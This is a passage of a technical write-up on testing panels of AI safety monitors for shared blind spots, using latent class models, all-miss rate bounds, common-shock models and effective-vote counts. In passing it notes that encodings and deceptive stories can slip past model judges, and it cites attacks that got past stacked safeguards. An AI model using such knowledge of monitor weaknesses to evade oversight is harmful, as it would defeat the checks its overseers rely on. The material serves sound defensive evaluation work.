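Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they measure the accuracy of diagnostic tests without knowing who is ill. They run several imperfect tests on the same people and fit a latent class model, which uses the pattern of results to estimate how common the disease is and how often each test is wrong. The simplest version assumes that the tests' errors are independent among people with the disease and among people without it. Later versions allow for dependence, but the analyst has to choose its form.

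In *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, Albert and Dodd (2004) showed that assuming the wrong kind of dependence between tests biases the estimated error rates and prevalence. They also showed that, with few tests, models with different kinds of dependence may fit so similarly that comparing their fit cannot identify the right one.

Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, describe two common models of dependence between tests. A random-effects model gives each person a hidden, normally distributed quantity that affects every test, much as an attack's difficulty affects every monitor. In a finite mixture model, all the tests are right about one group of people, and their errors on everyone else are independent. That group resembles a set of attacks that every monitor catches. They report that ten or fewer tests are usually too few to tell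 the two models apart.

They fitted both models and the simplest one to five test results from each of 258 children in Uganda. All three passed a goodness-of-fit check based on simulated data. Two of them estimated that a stool test for the parasite Schistosoma had a miss rate of 21%, while the finite mixture model estimated 27%. That gap is only about one standard error, and the estimates barely differed for a second dataset, from Ghana.

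Their simulations gave much larger errors. With five tests, 250 people and a disease that affected 8% of them, estimates of a test's sensitivity could be wrong by as much as 40 percentage points on average when the data came from a random-effects model. The three fitted models tended to agree in this setting even though they were wrong, and their poor fit was the only sign of a problem.

Testers of monitors know which items are attacks, so they can count each monitor's misses directly, and the medical results don't cast doubt on those miss rates. But the medical finding that a good fit doesn't identify the source of the dependence still applies. If a tester used a latent class model on unlabelled live traffic, the miss rates would be in doubt too.

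In medicine, plots of residual correlations and chi-squared statistics are also unreliable for finding dependent pairs of tests, according to earlier work cited by Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*. They tried including a dependence term for every pair of tests, with a method that shrinks unneeded terms towards zero. This worked reasonably well when the tests were dependent only among people with the disease, but the fitting procedure often failed to converge on an answer when the dependence was more complex.

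In their simulations, they based the pattern of dependence among one set of tests for the disease leishmaniasis on how those tests work. Two tests respond to the patient's antibodies and two to the amount of parasite in the body, so each pair should have related errors. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) likewise concludes that analysts must justify their assumptions about dependence partly with biological knowledge of how the tests produce results. For monitors, the equivalent knowledge is what input each one receives, which model it uses and what its developer trained it on.

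### Measuring difficulty from outside the panel

In medicine, the best remedy is to get definitive results for some of the patients. Albert and Dodd (2008) studied this approach in *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters*. According to the US National Institutes of Health's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, even a small share of definitive results made the estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence. In simulations by Koukounari and colleagues, definitive results for 20% of people greatly reduced the errors, though the bias in sensitivity could still reach 10 percentage points with 250 people.

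A definitive test can show whether a patient has a disease, but no such test exists for an attack's difficulty. The nearest equivalent is difficulty ratings from people who haven't seen the monitors' results. But people and language models can find different attacks hard. A person may be unable to read an attack in a simple encoding that a language model reads easily, and may see through a false story that fools most model judges. Adjusting for human ratings therefore removes only the difficulty that people can perceive, including any that comes from a weakness they share with the monitors.

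Errors in the difficulty ratings also leave easier and harder attacks mixed within each group. In the earlier example with an easier and a harder half, sorting the attacks perfectly reduced the odds ratio from 3.0 to 1. If the raters put a fifth of each half in the wrong group, the odds ratio falls only to 2.0. A tester who trusted the ratings would wrongly conclude that the monitors share a weakness.

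Random rating errors therefore make shared weakness look larger than it is, while estimating difficulty from a panel of similar monitors makes it look smaller. If a pair of monitors shows a clear excess of shared misses under both methods, the evidence is stronger than from either method alone.

Unrelated detectors can replace human raters for estimating how hard each attack is to catch. To study two judges from one family, a tester might use probes on other models, judges from other companies and a classifier trained on different data. This assumes that those detectors don't share the judges' weakness, which the tester can't confirm from the same catch-or-miss record. A judge from another company, for example, may have been trained on much of the same data.

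### Choosing a varied reference pool

Jo and colleagues recommend a diverse and representative set of models and questions, and prove that variety makes the latent estimates more stable. They show that if another set of difficulties and abilities predicts almost the same results as the best fit, its distance from that fit cannot exceed a limit proportional to $1/\sqrt{h}$. Here $h$ measures how much the models and questions vary in the direction in which they vary least.

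A stable estimate of difficulty can still be wrong. For example, every case was equally hard for the 25 artificial models in the income experiment. When a pool contains many such models, real differences in difficulty can look like shared weakness.

Suppose half the monitors in a large pool are like A and B, which miss 2% of the easier half of the attacks and 38% of the harder half. The other monitors miss 20% of attacks at random. A Rasch model then estimates miss rates of about 11% on the easier half and 29% on the harder half. A and B miss fewer of the easier attacks and more of the harder ones than the model estimates, so their residuals have a correlation of about 0.06, even though their misses are related only through attack difficulty. Their original phi was 0.20, so nearly a third of that correlation remains and looks like a shared weakness. A model that estimates each monitor's sensitivity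 to difficulty separately could avoid this by giving the random monitors a sensitivity of zero.

The pool should therefore contain competent monitors that work in different ways. A tester can also limit the influence of large families by fitting difficulty to one monitor from each family and using that scale to examine pairs within a family. This method produced the row with 267 predicted joint misses in the earlier table. That figure was correct because the families in that example shared nothing except difficulty. Real families may share more, and the scale would then again include some shared weakness.

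### Changing one feature of an attack

A tester can make matched versions of each attack that differ in one feature, instead of estimating difficulty. Suppose a tester writes 500 attacks in plain English and puts the same 500 in a simple encoding. A1 and A2 miss 10 of the same plain attacks and 110 of the same encoded ones, while B1 misses 25 of each type. The encoding has added 100 joint misses for A1 and A2, and B1's results show that encoded attacks aren't harder for every monitor.

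If B1's misses had also risen sharply, the tester couldn't tell whether encoded text was inherently hard or all three monitors had the same weakness. But the experiment would still have found a cause of their joint misses, which a developer could address by decoding text before the monitors read it. Matched versions are useful because they can expose a problem that affects the entire panel, whether it is classed as difficulty or a shared weakness.

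The method assumes that the edit changes only the intended feature. But encoding an attack also changes its length, and translating it may change its tone or make the request less explicit. An edited attack might also no longer work on the AI system that the monitors protect, so a monitor that lets it through may not have missed a real attack. The tester has to check that both the original and the edited version work. The method also covers only the features the tester thinks to change.

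### Running each monitor several times

Some monitors give different answers when they see the same attack twice. Repeated runs show how much of a monitor's miss record is consistent and how much is chance. Write $\phi_{AA}$ for the phi between two runs of A, and $\phi_{BB}$ for the same thing with B. If the random variation in each run is independent, the correlation between the two monitors' underlying chances of missing each attack is

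$$\frac{\phi_{AB}}{\sqrt{\phi_{AA}\,\phi_{BB}}}$$

Suppose A and B have the running example's phi of 0.33, and each judge has a phi of 0.5 with itself between repeated runs. Their underlying chances of a miss then have a correlation of 0.67. This is much higher than the phi from their single-run records because randomness in each run lowers the measured phi.

Running monitors repeatedly doesn't show why they miss the same attacks. Two judges may both miss an attack in every run because the attack is hard or because each judge has a particular weakness. Repeated runs add no information for a probe or a rule list that always gives the same answer.

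*Estimation of diagnostic test accuracy* uses repeats for a different purpose, to estimate the accuracy of a single medical test without knowing who is ill. Its "Rule of Three" requires each person to take the test at least three times. With labelled attacks, the accuracy is already known, and two runs are enough to calculate $\phi_{AA}$.

### Reporting several null models

Jo and colleagues advise analysts to choose a set of reasonable null models based on their beliefs about how the models work, not on the data, and to compare the results. They consider a conclusion defensible if it holds under all the null models. If it doesn't, they advise looking for the reason, as they did when they compared the clusters with provenance.

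Beath (2017), in *randomLCA*, gives an example of why fit alone shouldn't decide between models. In data on four signs of a heart attack, a model with a continuous scale fitted better, by a standard criterion, than one that divided patients into two groups. Beath had to assume at least two groups to keep the division between patients who had suffered a heart attack and those who hadn't.

A tester could report a pair's excess joint misses under three null models: plain independence, independence within each attack type, and a latent difficulty model fitted to a varied pool of monitors. A second latent difficulty model, fitted only to monitors similar to the pair, would show how much the answer depends on the pool. For A1 and A2, the excess ranged from 0 to 327 depending on the null model, so a single number would mislead anyone who didn't know which null model produced it.

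Agreement between null models is weaker evidence if they all learn difficulty from the same monitors. If the panel came entirely from family A, the one-parameter and two-parameter models would both find no excess, for the same reason. Similarly, in simulations by Koukounari and colleagues, three different models could agree on a badly wrong estimate.

### When difficulty belongs in the count

A developer estimating how many attacks a deployed system will let through should not adjust for attack difficulty, because a joint miss does the same harm whatever its cause. In the example with easier and harder halves, reporting only the adjusted odds ratio of 1 would leave out the 3.2 percentage points that uneven difficulty adds to the joint miss rate.

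Attackers can make this worse by choosing the attacks that work best. If they used only attacks like those in the harder half, both monitors would miss 14.4% of them, and the adjusted odds ratio would still be 1.

Removing difficulty makes sense when a developer is deciding whether to replace B or fix the system another way. If nearly every competent monitor tends to miss the same attacks, the developer would do better to train monitors on those attacks or send more of the uncertain cases to people. But difficulty is measured only against the monitors in the reference pool, and a new kind of monitor may catch the same attacks easily.

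## Can results for pairs predict how often every monitor misses?

When one flag is enough to stop an attack, a panel of monitors fails only on the attacks that every monitor misses. The all-miss rate is the share of attacks missed in this way. The 2×2 tables for every pair of monitors usually only narrow this rate down to a range.

Suppose monitor C joins A and B from the running example. Each of the three misses 10% of attacks, and each pair jointly misses 4%. Let $t$ be the all-miss rate. C also misses $t$ of the attacks that A and B jointly miss, so A and B miss 4% − $t$ that C catches. The same goes for the other pairs. Subtracting A's shared misses from its 10% leaves the attacks that only A misses:

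$$10\% - t - 2\,(4\% - t) = 2\% + t$$

All three monitors catch the remaining 82% − $t$. None of these shares can be negative, so $t$ can be anywhere from 0 to 4%. With 1,000 attacks, the two extremes are:

| | Lowest all-miss rate | Highest all-miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| All three miss | 0 | 40 |
| Exactly two miss | 120 | 0 |
| Exactly one misses | 60 | 180 |
| All three catch | 820 | 780 |

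Every pair has the same phi, odds ratio and tetrachoric correlation in both columns. Yet one panel catches every attack, while the other misses 40, as many as a panel of only A and B would miss.

For any three monitors that each miss less than a third of attacks, the limits are

$$\max(0,\; p_{AB}+p_{AC}-p_A,\; p_{AB}+p_{BC}-p_B,\; p_{AC}+p_{BC}-p_C) \;\le\; t \;\le\; \min(p_{AB},\,p_{AC},\,p_{BC})$$

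The range is narrower when the pairs overlap heavily. If each pair in the example jointly missed 8% of attacks, the all-miss rate would be between 6% and 8%. Occasionally the lower and upper limits are equal, as in the earlier example where three monitors missed 100 attacks each and the pairs shared 60, 60 and 20 misses. All three monitors must then have exactly 20 misses in common.

For larger panels, a computer can find the limits on the all-miss rate by linear programming, with one unknown for each possible pattern of catches and misses. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) credits this method to Hailperin (1965). Ten monitors have 1,024 patterns, which is easy to handle, but the number doubles with each new monitor. A bigger panel doesn't necessarily have a narrower range of possible all-miss rates. If ten monitors each miss 10% of attacks and every pair jointly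 misses 4%, all ten could still miss anywhere from 0 to 4% of attacks together.

Results for pairs can't determine how often every monitor misses, even when each pair is independent. If three monitors each miss 10% of attacks and each pair jointly misses exactly 1%, phi is zero for every pair. All three would miss 0.1% of attacks together if they were fully independent, but the true rate could be as high as 1%.

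### All-wrong questions among 67 language models

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied the same quantity for language models that answer questions. Chen's all-wrong rate is the share of questions that every model in a pool gets wrong. Any method that returns one of the models' answers, such as a majority vote or a router (a program that picks which model should answer each question), will also get those questions wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 minus the all-wrong rate.

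Chen uses an example of three models, each wrong half the time, to prove that pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models are wrong together. In the first case, all three are right on a quarter of the questions and exactly two are wrong on the rest. In the second, all three are wrong on a quarter and exactly one is wrong on the rest. Every pair is jointly wrong on 25% of questions in both cases, so the pairwise correlations match. But all three are wrong together on 0% of questions in the first case and 25% in the second. Chen presents this as an instance of a classical fact about probabilities, and the range of 0 to 4% above is another instance.

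Real models might still behave regularly enough for pairwise results to give a good prediction. To find out, Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. All 67 gave usable answers to 330 of the questions, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of those. That is 5.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 3.0% to 8.1%. Chen compared this with the predictions of several models of dependence, each calibrated to pairs:

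| | All-wrong rate |
|---|---:|
| **Observed** | 5.2% |
| Normal model with one common factor and the average tetrachoric correlation (0.78) | 2.1% |
| Normal model with a separate tetrachoric correlation for each pair | 2.3% |
| Clayton copula, which allows more extreme joint failures | 2.6% |
| Normal model with one common factor and the average phi (0.53) | 0.16% |

The last prediction is too low by a factor of 32, mostly because it uses phi where the normal model requires the correlation between hidden scores. Chen made this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis. In the running example, using the phi of 0.33 as the hidden correlation would predict 23 joint misses for A and B instead of the observed 40. A model calibrated this way is wrong even about the pairs, so its prediction for a whole panel is weak evidence about whether results for pairs are enough.

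With the correct calibration, the observed rate is about 2.5 times the one-factor prediction (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). The normal model with separate correlations does only slightly better, and its correlations had to be adjusted because they were inconsistent with each other. The adjustment lowered their average from 0.78 to 0.74, which probably lowered the prediction too.

Turkmen and colleagues found that a normal model fit well, but they based this on charts for much smaller groups of models. Those charts reveal little about the rare cases where every model fails.

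### Common-shock failure

Chen explains the excess with a common-shock model. With probability $\pi$, a question defeats every model at once. Otherwise each model errs independently with probability $\alpha_0$. The all-wrong rate for $m$ models is then

$$\pi + (1-\pi)\,\alpha_0^{\,m}$$

The all-or-nothing blind spot described earlier, which contained 3.6% of attacks, was a common shock. It fitted the running example's 2×2 table as well as the normal model did. Extending both models to larger panels, with every monitor and every pair the same as before, gives these all-miss rates:

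| Monitors | Normal model | Common shock |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 3.6% |

The two models agree for pairs because the tester fitted both to the results for pairs. Their predictions diverge as the panel grows because new monitors keep catching more attacks in the normal model, but in the common-shock model they help only outside the blind spot, where three monitors already catch nearly everything. Chen proves that the ratio between the two predictions is 1 for a panel of two and grows without limit as monitors are added.

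The real models followed this pattern. When Chen drew random subsets of the 67, the ratio of the observed all-wrong rate to the normal prediction rose steadily from 1.0 for two models to a median of 2.5 for the full pool.

This doesn't prove that some questions are impossible for every model. If each of the 67 models independently had a 1% chance of solving each very hard question, all 67 would still fail on about half of those questions. A group of nearly impossible questions would therefore look much like a group of impossible ones. Either group would contradict the normal model, which is the more important result for a developer.

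Wrong answer keys could also produce common shocks. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) compared the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks and treated unanimous disagreement with the official answer as a sign that the official answer is wrong. If ten of Chen's 17 all-wrong questions had faulty keys, the true rate would be 7 of 320, or 2.2%. Removing those questions would also lower the fitted correlations and therefore the normal model's prediction. Harmless items mislabelled as attacks have the same effect in a test of monitors, so someone should read every all-miss item before the tester reports the rate.

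Chen repeated the analysis on other tasks. The results are hard to square with the idea that average phi predicts the all-wrong rate:

| Task | Models | Questions | Average phi | All wrong | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 330 | 0.53 | 17 | 3.0% to 8.1% |
| Programming contests | 18 | 63 | 0.27 | 5 | 2.6% to 17.6% |
| Multiple-choice science | 52 | 130 | 0.25 | 0 | 0% to 2.8% |

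The programming and science tasks have nearly the same average phi, but all the models failed together on 8% of the programming problems and on none of the science questions. Faulty answer keys are less likely to explain the programming result, because Chen kept only problems for which the grader accepted a known correct solution. But the two tasks differ in the number of models and their accuracy, and the 8% is only five problems.

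The answer format also mattered. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the science questions and asked for free-form answers, 18 models were all wrong on 10 of them. Five language models judged these answers by majority vote. The count would have been 3 under the most lenient way of combining their judgements and 19 under the strictest. Part of the change may come from using fewer models. But multiple choice also makes joint failure unlikely, because if 52 models guess from four options, at least one will probably guess right.

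Joint failure among monitors may be closer to Chen's free-form tasks than to multiple choice, even though monitors have only two possible verdicts. A monitor that can't recognise an attack will nearly always let it through rather than pick a verdict at random, because its developer has set the threshold so that it rarely flags anything that looks harmless. This is only a guess, since Chen tested language models on exam-style questions that weren't designed to deceive them, and all the conclusions about the excess rest on a few dozen questions that every model got wrong.

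### Same pairs, different limits

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* reaches a similar conclusion about what happens as a developer keeps adding assessors. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) considers repeated attempts at security tasks, such as checking whether a configuration is safe. Each task has its own success probability $\Theta$, and attempts at the same task are independent. Coverage is the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeds. After $n$ attempts it is

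$$C_n = 1 - E\bigl[(1-\Theta)^n\bigr]$$

As $n$ grows, coverage approaches the share of tasks that have some chance of success. The average success rate and the pairwise correlation don't determine that share. In the paper's example, attempts succeed 10% of the time on average and have a pairwise correlation (phi) of 0.1. If success probabilities follow a beta distribution across tasks, coverage approaches 100%. If some tasks have a 19% chance of success and the rest have none, coverage never exceeds 52.6%.

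We can apply this to monitors drawn from one large population, with $\Theta$ as the chance that a monitor catches a given attack. In the running example, the average catch rate is 90% and phi is one third. With a beta distribution, the all-miss rate falls to 2.2% for three monitors and 0.3% for ten, and keeps falling towards zero. The alternative is the common shock again, with an all-miss rate that never drops below 3.6%. The paper proves that these are the two extremes. If $q$ is the average catch rate and $c$ is phi, the limit on coverage must lie between

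$$\frac{q}{q + c\,(1-q)} \quad\text{and}\quad 1$$

which is between 96.4% and 100% here.

A test with a fixed number of monitors can't establish the limit either. Suppose each monitor had a 0.1% chance of catching each attack in the 3.6% blind spot. A panel of ten would catch only about 1% of these attacks, so its records would look almost the same as if the monitors had no chance of catching them. But an unlimited number of such monitors would catch them all. A developer who can run only ten monitors should care about the all-miss rate for ten, which a test can measure.

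### What the ceiling means for a panel of monitors

Chen's ceiling is hard to reach for question-answering models, because the system has to work out which model is right. In one of Chen's experiments, a trained router achieved only about 9% of the possible gain over the best single model, and the confidence interval included zero. Combining monitors' verdicts on attacks is easier, because the right verdict is always to flag. If one flag is enough, the panel catches every attack that any member catches, so its catch rate is exactly 1 minus the all-miss rate.

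If the panel needs two flags, or a majority, it will also let through some attacks that one monitor caught. The all-miss rate is then the lowest miss rate the panel could have. A rule that combines scores can have a lower one. Suppose two monitors each flag scores above 0.8, and both give an attack 0.7. Both miss it, but a rule that flags an average above 0.6 would catch it. Chen's ceiling doesn't cover such a rule, because the rule's verdict can differ from every monitor's.

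Accepting any monitor's flag increases false alarms. The panel's false-alarm rate lies between the highest of its members' rates and their sum. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) makes this point about detectors that watch for changes in the inputs to a safety classifier. The best single detector caught 46 of 49 test cases, the best pair caught 48, and all three also caught 48, so the third detector added no catches but could still add false alarms. To keep the panel's false-alarm rate constant as the panel grows, a developer has to raise each monitor's threshold for flagging. Each monitor then misses more attacks, so an all-miss rate measured at the old thresholds would be too low.

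### The effective number of votes

Researchers often summarise a panel's dependence as an effective number of votes. The calculation starts from the share of monitors that miss each attack. If there are $k$ monitors with the same miss rate $p$ and an average phi of $\bar\phi$, the variance of that share is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k}\,\bigl[1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi\,\bigr]$$

For independent monitors, the factor in square brackets would be 1. Dividing $k$ by that factor gives the number of independent monitors that would produce the same variance:

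$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

This formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. If $\bar\phi$ is 0, all $k$ votes count, and if it is 1, they count as a single vote.

Guneet Kohli applied it to nine language models from seven families in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An error meant disagreeing with the majority of 100 human annotators. Error rates ranged from 28% to 36%, and phi averaged 0.391, so the effective number was

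$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

with a 95% interval from 2.07 to 2.31. A second method, which divides the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue of their table of phis, gave 2.16. If average phi stayed the same, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. Choosing one judge from each of the seven families didn't help, as the effective number fell to 1.93.

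The number helps explain why a majority vote was barely more accurate than the best single judge. The vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%.

But the effective number doesn't determine the all-miss rate, because it depends only on pairs. The two extreme panels at the start of this section both have 1.8 effective votes, but one lets through 40 attacks and the other lets through none. Raising the average miss rate to the power of the effective number, as if the panel contained that many independent monitors, can also give the wrong rate. For Kohli's judges, the result is $0.325^{2.18}$, or 8.6%, but all nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, or 5.1%. A normal model with one common factor and the judges' average error rate and phi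 predicts about 5%, so pairwise results sometimes predict the all-miss rate of a small panel well.

That 5.1% is less than a fifth of the best judge's error rate of 28.2%. A panel worth "two votes" under majority voting could therefore be worth much more when one correct verdict is enough. The comparison is loose because Kohli's judges chose among three labels, and no simple rule could have identified the one correct judge. Still, a low effective number alone isn't a good reason to remove monitors from a one-flag panel.

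Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict even a majority vote's accuracy. On 400 pairs of answers from a benchmark for judges, three frontier models from different companies had an effective number of 1.41, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of 11 judges had a higher effective number, 3.83, but its majority vote was right only 91.5% of the time because many of its judges were weaker. Hossain and colleagues also found that errors concentrated in one group of judges could lower the average correlation while making majority decisions less reliable.

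### Counting all-miss attacks directly

A tester who has run every monitor on every attack can calculate the all-miss rate directly by counting the attacks that all the monitors miss and dividing by the total number of attacks. The Clopper–Pearson interval for joint misses works here too. If the three monitors in the running example all miss 25 of 1,000 attacks, the all-miss rate is 2.5%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 3.7%. This interval doesn't depend on how the monitors' misses are related, but near-duplicate attacks still make it too narrow.

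Chen uses the lower end of such an interval, because a high all-wrong rate shows that combining models can't help much. A developer who wants to show that a panel is safe needs the upper end. Getting the upper end below 0.1% takes about 3,700 attacks, none of them missed by every monitor. The same limit would hold for a larger panel that includes these monitors at the same thresholds, because adding a monitor can't raise the all-miss rate.

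Missing results can bias the count. Chen could use only questions for which every model had a result. In the free-form science test, this left 79 of 130 questions. The models had done worse on the excluded questions, so the true all-wrong rate was probably higher. A tester whose judge sometimes times out or refuses to answer should rerun the judge on those attacks instead of discarding them, or decide in advance whether a timeout or refusal counts as a miss.

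Choosing the panel and measuring it on the same attacks also makes the result look too good. Ten monitors form 120 possible panels of three, and the one with the fewest all-misses may have come out best partly by luck. If that panel has no all-misses in 1,000 attacks, the usual upper limit on its all-miss rate is 0.37%. Dividing the 2.5% error probability by 120 to account for all the panels raises the limit to 0.84%. Testing the chosen panel on fresh attacks avoids the problem.

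A direct count still applies only to attacks like those in the test. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six safeguards separately and found that 47% of attempts got a harmful request past every one of them. When they attacked the six as a single system, 57% of attempts succeeded. Combining safeguards also increased false refusals. When seven safeguards were tested separately, 60% of harmless requests were refused by at least one of them, but the combined stack refused 83%. Some of the safeguards changed the prompt or the way the model generated its answer, and together they caused refusals that none of them caused alone. Monitors that only read text and activations shouldn't interact like this, but attackers can still search for prompts that get past the whole panel.

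### When to add a fitted model

If a test finds a few dozen attacks that every monitor missed, a latent model adds little to the direct count. The model is useful for predicting what the test didn't measure, such as the all-miss rate at new thresholds or for monitors that haven't all run on the same attacks. When the count is zero, it can also give a rough estimate based on attacks that most of the monitors missed. But that estimate depends on an assumption about the hardest attacks, where Chen found the normal model too optimistic, so a narrow interval from the model doesn't replace the exact upper limit.

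The tester can check the model against smaller groups before relying on it. A panel of ten contains 120 groups of three and 210 groups of four. If the model fits the pairs but underestimates the all-miss rates of these groups, and the error grows with group size, the attacks probably include some that are nearly certain to beat every monitor. Adding a common shock is then a reasonable next step. If $\pi$ is the share of attacks that defeat everyone and $M$ is the normal model's all-miss rate for the rest, the panel's all-miss rate is

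$$\pi + (1-\pi)\,M$$

The shock adds only one parameter, but it can't be estimated precisely from a few all-miss attacks. The tester should fit the model with and without the shock and report both predictions. For ten monitors like those in the running example, the simple versions of the two models gave all-miss rates of 0.4% and 3.6%, and this gap matters more than the sampling error in either prediction.
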